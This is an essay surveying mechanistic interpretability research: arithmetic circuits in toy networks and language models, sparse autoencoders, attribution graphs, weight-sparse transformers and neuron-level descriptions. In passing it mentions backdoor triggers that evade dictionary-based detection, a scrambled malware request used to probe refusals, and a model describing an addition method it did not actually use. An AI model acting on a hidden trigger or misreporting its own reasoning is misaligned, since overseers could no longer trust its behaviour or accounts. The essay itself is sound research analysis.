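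Researchers also disagreed about related tasks. In one, a network receives two ways of rearranging five objects and must output the result of doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks do this with a generalised form of the Clock, which represents each rearrangement as a grid of numbers and multiplies the grids. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) reports a different mechanism. Almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to one block of rearrangements, called a coset. One neuron, for instance, sorted the 120 possible rearrangements into six blocks of 20. On this account, the network finds the answer by working out which blocks contain it.

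McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tried to reconcile these findings using the Chinese remainder theorem. Several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors like 91 can. However, McCracken and colleagues found that each neuron narrows the answer down to an approximate block of candidates, and that a few frequencies together single out the right one. They found this in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention, with one to four layers. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that do the same search with different data structures.

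Their description covers far more networks than the Clock or the Pizza does (Kitcher's "range"), but it implies less about each one (his "stringency"). For example, you couldn't predict from it that a Pizza network will have trouble with opposite numbers. The extension to rearrangements is also still a conjecture, which the coset findings support but no one has yet proved in general.

### How language models add

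A general-purpose language model might add quite differently from a network trained only on sums. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used short prompts for the four basic operations, such as "226 − 68 =", and kept only those that the model answered correctly. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with averages, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

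About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to get high scores, and most of them respond to simple patterns. One is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even or when the two numbers are equal. No single neuron can establish that 226 − 68 is 158, but many raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", something between a general algorithm and a memorised list of sums.

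An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to some type of rule. The researchers then switched off the neurons one type at a time. On sums the rule covered, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it usually fell less on other sums. So the rules help cause the answers. But the 96% figure describes the whole circuit, not the rules. The matching was also loose, since a neuron counted as following a rule if the sums that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the sums the rule covers.

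Kantamneni and Tegmark came to a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using additions with numbers from 0 to 99. In all three models, the activations for a number fit a shape they call a generalised helix. It combines a straight line, along which position grows with the number, with circles on which position repeats every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Adding on these circles is the Clock method again, with periods that suit decimal numbers. To add 17 and 35 on the circle of period 10, a model would go round by seven tenths of a turn and then by another five tenths. That makes one full turn and two tenths, so the last digit is 2. On the circle of period 100, the same sum ends at 52 hundredths of a turn.

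They tested the helix by intervening on GPT-J. On a prompt with the wrong first number, patching in the fitted helix for the right one raised the correct answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the model's real activations. They also wrote formulas based on these periods for the most important 1% of the model's neurons, which gave about 75% of the performance of the real values. They couldn't find out how the model turns the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum, and they say the Clock may be only one of the methods it uses.

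Both papers cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't explain why their accounts of addition differ. But they may be describing the same neurons. A neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 2 follows a heuristic in one paper's terms and marks the peak of a wave with period 10 in the other's. The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 could be the peak of a slower wave.

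The two papers disagree about how the neurons are related. If the heuristics are independent, a neuron for answers that end in 2 gives us no reason to expect one for answers that end in 3, but if the neurons all come from a few waves, we could predict the whole family from the waves' periods. Neither paper tests this directly. There may also be no single answer for a whole model, since *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that heuristics and exact computation could coexist in it.

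### Why a patchwork might be the default

Freeborn treats the modular addition network and the bag of heuristics as opposite outcomes and gives three reasons why training usually ends in a patchwork of local solutions. A patchwork is always available, because large networks can fit even random labels, which follow no rule. It is easy to find, because training works by small adjustments, and fitting each kind of input separately is easier than finding what the different kinds have in common. It is also stable, because once the network gets every training example right, training has no measured error left to reduce.

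Freeborn argues that a general solution emerges only when something counteracts these advantages. In the modular addition network, he identifies a steady pressure towards simplicity from weight decay, and a regularity that the network could represent. He suggests more tentatively that the form of the input also matters, since giving each number its own token kept the structure of the problem intact. He says that adding parameters would not help by itself, because the network could still be a patchwork, only a larger one.

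Research on grokking supports the part about pressure. Barez and colleagues describe an account by Varma and colleagues in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one under weight decay. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while the general rule needs the same weights however many examples there are, so the network should memorise when there are few enough examples. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if training continued on a much smaller set of sums, and experiments confirmed this.

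But on the same account, the amount of data also matters, a condition Freeborn doesn't list. Nanda and colleagues found no late jump when there were enough training pairs, because the errors on training pairs and new pairs fell together, so a patchwork doesn't always come first. The pressure may not have to come from an explicit penalty either. Nanda and colleagues cite Thilak and colleagues, who argue that grokking can also result from an instability in the training algorithm.

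The comparison with language models is weaker evidence because the two cases differ in many ways. The modular network was trained on thousands of examples of a single operation, whose answers go round in a circle. Language models learn ordinary addition, whose answers don't cycle, along with everything else in their training text. They are also commonly trained with weight decay. Freeborn can reply that weight decay puts no pressure on arithmetic in particular, but he would then need a way to measure such pressure without looking at the outcome. He also relies only on the heuristics paper and doesn't discuss the evidence for the helix.

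He attributes the heuristics partly to how language models break numbers into pieces. That doesn't fit this case, because Nikankin and colleagues used only single-token numbers, as in the modular network. They suspected that splitting numbers into digits might even favour a proper algorithm, since the methods people use depend on separate digits.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides more controlled evidence from models trained on addition from scratch. The models learned circular representations when numbers spanned several tokens, because they had to compute each piece as a remainder after division by 1,000. With one token per number, several strategies worked, and the result depended on the training algorithm. This supports Freeborn's suggestion that the form of the input matters, although here splitting the numbers helped.

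Fu and colleagues also trained language models of about 300 million parameters on the same text, changing one factor at a time. Patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers appeared in all of the models, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the text. In a transformer, a simple classifier could usually read a number's last digit from these patterns. In an LSTM, an older kind of network, the period-10 pattern was stronger, but the classifier did no better than chance. Finding such patterns in a model's activations is therefore not enough to show that it adds numbers on a circle. Nanda and colleagues, and Kantamneni and Tegmark, have better evidence because they also intervened on the computation.

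### Few kinds of part, many uses

The pieces of a patchwork can be related, although Freeborn's contrast assumes they have little to do with one another. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found an example in Llama-3.1-8B when they asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for plain numbers, and later converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle, where one would expect it to move six places round.

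The researchers showed this by copying activations between prompts. Copying the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from a question about months into a sum made it output the total it had computed for the month in more than 60% of cases, counting those where it added an extra 100. Even when the model got the month wrong, the copied activations often revealed that it had computed the correct total but failed to convert it to a month. For twenty months after October, for example, it reached 30 but did not convert this to June.

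The model does most of the adding in 28 neurons of one layer, about 0.2% of that layer. It uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They fall into groups, and each group computes where the sum lies on a circle of a particular period, such as 2, 5 or 10. These few periods account for the whole set, though someone who looked at only one neuron might reasonably call it a heuristic. This suggests that the neurons are related, at least in this model. It doesn't make the whole procedure general, because the model converts the sum back to a month in a separate step that has its own errors.

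In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found similar sharing among the heuristic neurons of three Llama-3 models. Many of the same neurons were important whether a problem was written in symbols, words or Python code, and they tended to follow the same types of rule. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. But both runs involved the same numbers, so the activations may simply have carried the finished answer across.

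The modular addition network is less unified than the phrase "one rule" suggests. It runs the same calculation at five frequencies because one is not reliable enough, and the Pizza network got only a third of its sums right with a single circle. Both kinds of system combine many imperfect parts. The difference between them is a matter of degree, since it depends on how many of those parts we can derive from a common pattern.

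Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that we should stop asking whether language models in general rely on shallow rules or deep ones, and ask instead which mechanisms handle a given task in a given model. They distinguish three levels of organisation. At the lowest, a model forms features that connect different descriptions of the same thing. At the next, it connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. At the highest, a compact circuit replaces a set of memorised facts, as happens in grokking. The higher levels don't displace simple heuristics, and several mechanisms may work on one task in parallel. Anthropic researchers found, for example, that a model adds two numbers using one pathway for the approximate size of the answer and another for its exact digits.

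The answer varies between models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) located the directions in a model's activations that control its answers to sums, then kept only the 11 that best matched the periodic waves. These 11 directions had 84% of the full effect in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 23% in Gemma4-12B, a newer model that writes numbers one digit at a time.

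Gemma's arithmetic was still unified in that the model arranges numbers in much the same way whether it gets a sum as text or as a picture. The researchers found that it represents the results along different directions in the two formats, and that directions learned from one format had only about half their usual effect in the other. After a single rotation and rescaling, they had 91% of their usual effect. However, the waves that explain most of Llama's addition explain little of how Gemma adds.

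## How much of a large language model do features and circuits explain?

Addition is a small part of what a language model does, and we need a standard for judging how much of the rest researchers have explained. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed a demanding one in a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's sceptical essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Researchers would divide a model into parts and, for almost any part picked at random, be able to give an explanation that accounts for 90% of the optimization that training applied to it. Roughly speaking, if they understood a whole model this well, they could use their explanation to build an AI that worked as well as the original would have if it had been trained with 90% as much computation.

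Such an explanation can be long. Greenblatt guessed that human concepts would make it at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, it would then be at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Nobody could hold all of it in mind, but researchers could consult it to answer particular questions.

The parts have to be chosen at random because researchers usually study the ones that look easiest. Greenblatt complained that even the explanations of these hand-picked parts typically performed worse than much smaller models. He estimated that the work on InceptionV1's curve detectors, which Kästner and Crook admire, explained about 50% of the loss but probably well under 10% of the optimization.

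### Turning loss into compute

Those two percentages can differ so much because training has steeply diminishing returns. Researchers usually calculate the loss recovered like this:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with the explanation) ÷ (ablated loss − intact loss)

Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 12 when researchers ablate the part they are studying, and that ten times as much training compute lowers the loss by about 11%. We can then work out how much compute it would take to train a model that matches this one's loss when the explanation replaces that part.

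| Loss with the explanation | Loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.01 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 2.24 | 97.6% | 10% |
| 2.52 | 94.8% | 1% |

An explanation that recovers 97.6% of the loss would do only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. To meet Greenblatt's standard, the explanation would have to recover 99.9%.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI made this conversion for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained an autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million features on one layer of the model. For each token, the autoencoder uses only a fixed number of features, the ones that match the layer's activations most strongly.

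When the autoencoder's approximations replaced GPT-4's real activations at one layer, they recovered 98.2% of the loss. But GPT-4 then performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

Even the 10% figure overstates how much is understood, since it counts all 16 million features whether or not anyone can say what they mean. The team pointed out that a large enough dictionary could reconstruct the activations perfectly with one feature active at a time, but it would be a lookup table with no structure worth studying. Descriptions of features can also be misleading. One feature is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but a common scoring method gives the description "the word 'stop'" a high score because it hardly penalises descriptions for being too broad.

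Bigger dictionaries reduced the error, but the fitted curve levels off above zero. This may be because part of the activity is unstructured noise, which no list of features would capture efficiently. Larger models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy.

### Features of the model or of its data?

An autoencoder can also find patterns in the data that the model doesn't use. Lucius Bushnaq described how this might happen in the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a discussion between Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and others. In his example, a network draws animals using fifty variables, such as furriness, size and tail length. An autoencoder trained on its activations might find a "giraffe" feature and an "elephant" feature, because people ask for those animals. But the layers that draw the animals have no variable for either. With the right settings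 of the fifty variables, those layers could draw a unicorn even if there were none in the training data.

A commenter called nostalgebraist replied that this network does only one thing, whereas a language model can do a huge number of things, roughly one at a time. Sparse features suit that situation better. Sam Marks reported a partial test, in which he and his collaborators trained autoencoders on a small language model, Pythia-70m, and then on the same model with random weights. If the features came only from the data, both sets should have looked equally good. With random weights, the best features picked out only single words, and most showed no obvious pattern. So the features reflect something the model has learned, although the model could still be computing with other variables.

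### Tracing a single prompt

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations but not the calculation that produced them. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, also using a few features from a large dictionary, so it can replace the layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If a model strengthens the same piece of information over seven layers, the transcoder can represent this as one feature instead of a chain of seven. This shortens the explanation but may hide steps that the model takes.

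Replacing every MLP layer in this way produces what the Anthropic team calls a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The team had kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the test prompts were not a representative sample. The team also built a dictionary of 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. About 235 of them were active on each token, and the reconstruction error was still 21.7%.

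To correct these errors for a particular prompt, the researchers run the original model, measure how far the transcoder's output is off at each point, and add the difference back as an "error node". They also fix the attention patterns to those of the original. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is no evidence that the explanation is right, because even a very poor replacement would match once its errors were corrected this way.

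With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect = activation of the first feature × weight between the two

If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, the "Dallas" feature adds 2 to the "Texas" feature's input. An attribution graph is a diagram of all such effects between the words of the prompt and the output. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so researchers keep only the parts that most influence the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.

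Error nodes affect other nodes, but nothing in the graph explains the error nodes themselves. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure what share of the influence on the output they can trace back to the prompt entirely through features. In one example from the 18-layer model, this share was 61%.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model outputs "Austin". It might have inferred that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or memorised a similar sentence.

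In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. Together these lead to "Austin". Since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested the account by intervening on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the features that promote capitals largely unaffected, and made Haiku name other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features found using a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

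These results are good evidence for the two-step account, but the graph also has direct connections from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut as well as the two steps. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt they investigated.

For "36+59", one path in the graph goes from the approximate sizes of the numbers to a sum of about 92. Another goes from the final digits, 6 and 9, to a sum that ends in 5. The two paths combine to give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but nothing in the graph corresponded to that method. Interventions mostly had the expected effects, though not exactly. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing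 the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

The feature that handles 6 + 9 is also active on text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, because the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The 6 + 9 feature is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and company accounts. An explanation that uses this feature can derive many outputs from one pattern, which is what Kitcher asks for.

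### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave what they judged to be satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph explains the choice of a single token, and they say even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For example, they found signs that Haiku chooses a rhyming word before it begins a line of verse, but features for the planned word appeared in only about half of the poems. They couldn't tell whether Haiku hadn't planned a word in the other poems or the dictionary lacked the right features.

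The most serious omission is how attention patterns are formed. The graphs take these patterns as given, so they show what information moves from one word to another but not why. For example, Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The graph doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt", a mechanism that older research on induction heads had explained. Similarly, when Haiku correctly answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph shows that it copied the letter from option B but not how it identified 1945 as the right year.

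Error nodes sometimes prevent researchers from tracing a behaviour. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware, scrambling the request's spelling and capitals, it refused. They couldn't trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Dictionaries may also miss behaviour that is absent from the text used to train them. In a later review of his essay, Charbel-Raphaël wrote that autoencoders had worked better than he expected. But he argued that if a model has been trained to misbehave only after a secret trigger, an autoencoder trained on text without the trigger won't reveal the misbehaviour.

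The graphs also show only active features, but inactive ones can matter. Haiku has features for declining to answer that are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku makes up an answer, researchers need to know why those features are off.

Many features are narrower than the labels people give them. The Anthropic researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They therefore group related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

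Finally, the replacement model may reach the same activations as the original model through different computations. To check, the researchers made the same change in both models and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but differed more with each further layer. The graphs are therefore more trustworthy for short steps than for long chains, unless someone has tested the whole chain, as the researchers did in the Dallas example.

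### Training a model to be readable

Leo Gao, who also led the work on GPT-4's features, has tried changing the model instead of the tools used to interpret it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers in which nearly every weight is zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer as training went on, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

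The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks that each required choosing between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well with everything else fixed at its average activation. At the same overall level of performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

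One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

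Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would make the model close one bracket instead of two, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence that the researchers had understood the circuit, because their explanation led them to a mistake they hadn't been looking for.

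The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, however, and chose them because they looked simple. Each took about a day. Even these circuits don't cover everything their components do. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and only nine of them are used for the task.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability. On the compute scale, that is a loss of at least 99%. In a comment on *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, a member of the team called these figures quite pessimistic, because the team had made little effort to be efficient, but still thought the method unlikely ever to match the best ordinary training. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, larger models were more capable and easier to interpret, but the team struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of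 millions of nonzero weights.

Most people want to understand the dense models that already exist. Gao and colleagues made a start by training a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double quotation with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, about whether a line of code should end with a colon. These experiments show that the two models represent some of the same information in ways that researchers can match up, but not that the dense model uses the same short circuit.

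*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), a follow-up, looks at single weights instead of whole circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. When 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, this guarantees a high total share, so only the result for the nonzero weights tells us much. The gap between sparse and dense models is further evidence that what makes sparse models readable may be missing from the models people use.

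### What share has been explained?

The proportion explained depends on which behaviours we count. For a few hand-picked tasks in small sparse models, researchers can explain almost everything that affects the choice between two tokens. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they can partly explain single outputs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. We can't use either result to estimate how much of a large model's overall behaviour features and circuits explain, because researchers didn't choose the tasks or prompts at random.

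Only the GPT-4 result is on Greenblatt's scale, and it was 10%, compared with the 90% he asks for. That figure came from replacing just one layer, and features that no one had described counted in full. An AI built only from what people could say about GPT-4 would surely have done much worse. The figure is from 2024 and dictionaries may have improved since, but in a later survey Barez and colleagues wrote that people build these systems "without fully understanding how they work".

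Better tools might close much of the gap. Anthropic's researchers expect to replace cross-layer transcoders with something better, and consider attention one of the most important problems to solve next. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, a sparser model or a larger dictionary would only produce a longer explanation.

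## Can a large model's own neurons be described briefly?

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and weight-sparse models all let researchers avoid interpreting a large language model's own neurons, which most had stopped trying to do. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped persuade them to stop, argued that this was a mistake. Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, claims that most neurons in modern models have one main function. If so, researchers could explain a model using the parts it computes with, and their diagrams would need no error nodes.

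### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The most famous evidence that neurons are hard to describe briefly was the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI used one language model to describe the neurons of another, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

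Superposition, the overlapping of many features in the same neurons, offered an explanation for why a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. It also gave researchers a reason to give up on describing neurons briefly. A network could overlap its features in many ways that work about equally well, so learning that a neuron responds to cats gives no clue that it also responds to cars. Researchers would have to separate the features before they could study the network.

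But a neuron can have several meanings without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features. One feature raises both activations, while the other raises the first activation and lowers the second. The first neuron responds to both features, so it is polysemantic. Yet the layer has as many neurons as features, and the features' directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Measuring along those directions, instead of reading one neuron at a time, would show each feature clearly.

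Something similar may be true of AlexNet, an early image classifier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared its neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand than those based on principal components.

### A second look at InceptionV1

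According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that he and his colleagues misread InceptionV1. He contends that the neuron for cars and cats responds to a V shape that both share. Olah and colleagues looked for a shared property in 2020 and found none. Researchers can easily test the new proposal by showing the neuron plain V shapes, much as they showed artificial curves to the curve detectors.

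Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit behind the original claim of superposition, in which a car feature spreads into dog neurons. At the time, the team thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He objects that no later neuron reads that combination. He also says it was the only such circuit he saw and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published another.

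Cammarata's main evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but added later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Superposition does not easily explain this difference, because a network with the same number of neurons and the same pictures to learn should have had about as much need to represent several features with one neuron.

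Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the small networks stood for broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large network had separate neurons for particular cars. If networks resort to superposition when they run out of room, the small ones should have packed unrelated things together instead. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises other parts of the essay, in which layers forced down to very few neurons seemed to stay interpretable and sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

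These experiments are the strongest part of the case, because the two theories predict different results. They suggest that a realistic image classifier doesn't need superposition, although it can happen, since toy networks did learn to overlap their features. A language model has far more to store than an image classifier, so it has to be checked separately.

### One main job

Neurons in many recent language models are slightly more complicated than the made-up car detector. Each one computes two weighted sums of its inputs, *g* and *u*, and combines them:

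activation = SiLU(*g*) × *u*

SiLU is a smoother version of ReLU, so the activation is close to zero when *g* is well below zero. When *g* is high (researchers say the gate is open), the activation can be strongly positive or negative, depending on *u*. The two signs can have different meanings, so Cammarata counts them separately and calls each a pole.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and they don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

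Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on these numbers. They depend partly on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it. For example, one neuron responds strongly to text about the *Titanic* but weakly to stories of other voyages and descriptions of steam engines. The numbers also depend on what counts as one job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two. He thinks a single score for cleanliness isn't very important, and says he included one because early readers wanted at least a rough figure.

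He proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new meanings from earlier ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Recursive generalization would explain why these particular meanings share a neuron, whereas under superposition they share it only because they don't interfere with each other.

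This makes the 90% estimate harder to refute. Someone who saw only the finished neuron would have no reason to expect "iy" and "do it yourself" to go together without being told the missing step. One can connect almost any two ideas with enough steps in between, so the explanation "these meanings are related" is, in Deutsch's terms, easy to vary. The estimate would be more convincing if the same judges also examined fake neurons, made by mixing the texts that activate two real ones. If they found a single job in many of the fakes, the 90% figure would be little evidence that real neurons have one.

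Watching neurons during training is a better test, because researchers can't choose the order in which meanings appear. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least readable neurons he could find. He reports that their meanings spread to neighbouring concepts, as his theory predicts.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

Another way to reduce the role of judgement is to test whether someone who has only a neuron's description can predict when it will be active. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), published in November as a companion to Cammarata's essay. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that its MLP layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

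| Test | Result | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations | Loss rises by 2.9% | The intact model |
| Predict from a description whether a neuron will be active in a passage | 95% accuracy | Random text |
| Simulate a neuron's strong activations from a description | 73% of the damage from ablating it restored | The most damage that could be restored |
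| Write text that activates a neuron | Stronger activation than any seen before | A collection of 10 billion tokens |

The ablation shows that a model depends mostly on its strong activations, which are also the ones that researchers find easiest to describe. But a 2.9% rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute. In the earlier example, ten times as much compute lowered the loss by 11%. If the same were true of this model, the 2.9% rise would leave it only as good as one trained with about 57% of the compute. Greenblatt's standard was 90%, so the model would fall short even before researchers replaced any neurons with descriptions.

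The 92.2% also leaves out an expert that is active on every token. As inneratom-ai (2026) explains in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the Goodfire team kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router had chosen, but kept all the neurons in this other expert. If we count those too, the team kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together would be more efficient, with 12% kept for the same rise in loss.

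Before describing the neurons, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate each one and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped each neuron's activations by these connections, calling the groups modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Because this method defines a neuron's role by what it does in the network, it leaves less room for a judge to imagine a connection between two texts. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

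AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions. A separate model used each description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. Its 95% accuracy is hard to interpret because the comparison passages were random text, which makes the test easy. If a neuron responds only to the *Titanic*, the description "ships" would do almost as well as a precise one, since few random passages mention any ship. Passages about other ships, such as the *Lusitania*, would be a harder test.

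Accuracy also matters more when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in 1 passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both for passages that activate it and for passages that don't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but would also wrongly pick out 4,995 others. Fewer than 2% of its positive predictions would be correct.

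The 73% comes from a more demanding test, in which a model had to predict a neuron's activation token by token. It is a share of the damage that could be undone, not of all the damage. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 10 units and a simulation could undo at most 8 of them, a score of 73% means that the description undid about 5.8. The test replaces one neuron while the others work normally. If researchers simulated every neuron at once, the errors would build up from layer to layer.

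The synthetic texts are perhaps the most impressive result. An agent that can write text that activates a neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text must have identified something that drives the neuron. It may not have identified everything, because a description can be good enough to produce activating text and still miss one of the neuron's modes.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, answers Goodfire by going back to the original motivation for the research. Elhage and colleagues had hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen, including behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A description that works on ordinary text may not cover such situations. The synthetic texts go some way towards answering this concern, since they test the descriptions on inputs that the collection didn't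 contain.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Researchers outside Goodfire have also found that neurons are more useful than the field assumed. In January 2026, months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons between neurons and autoencoders were unfair because they measured the output of an MLP layer, after the layer had mixed its neurons together. Measuring the neurons themselves gave circuits about 100 times smaller.

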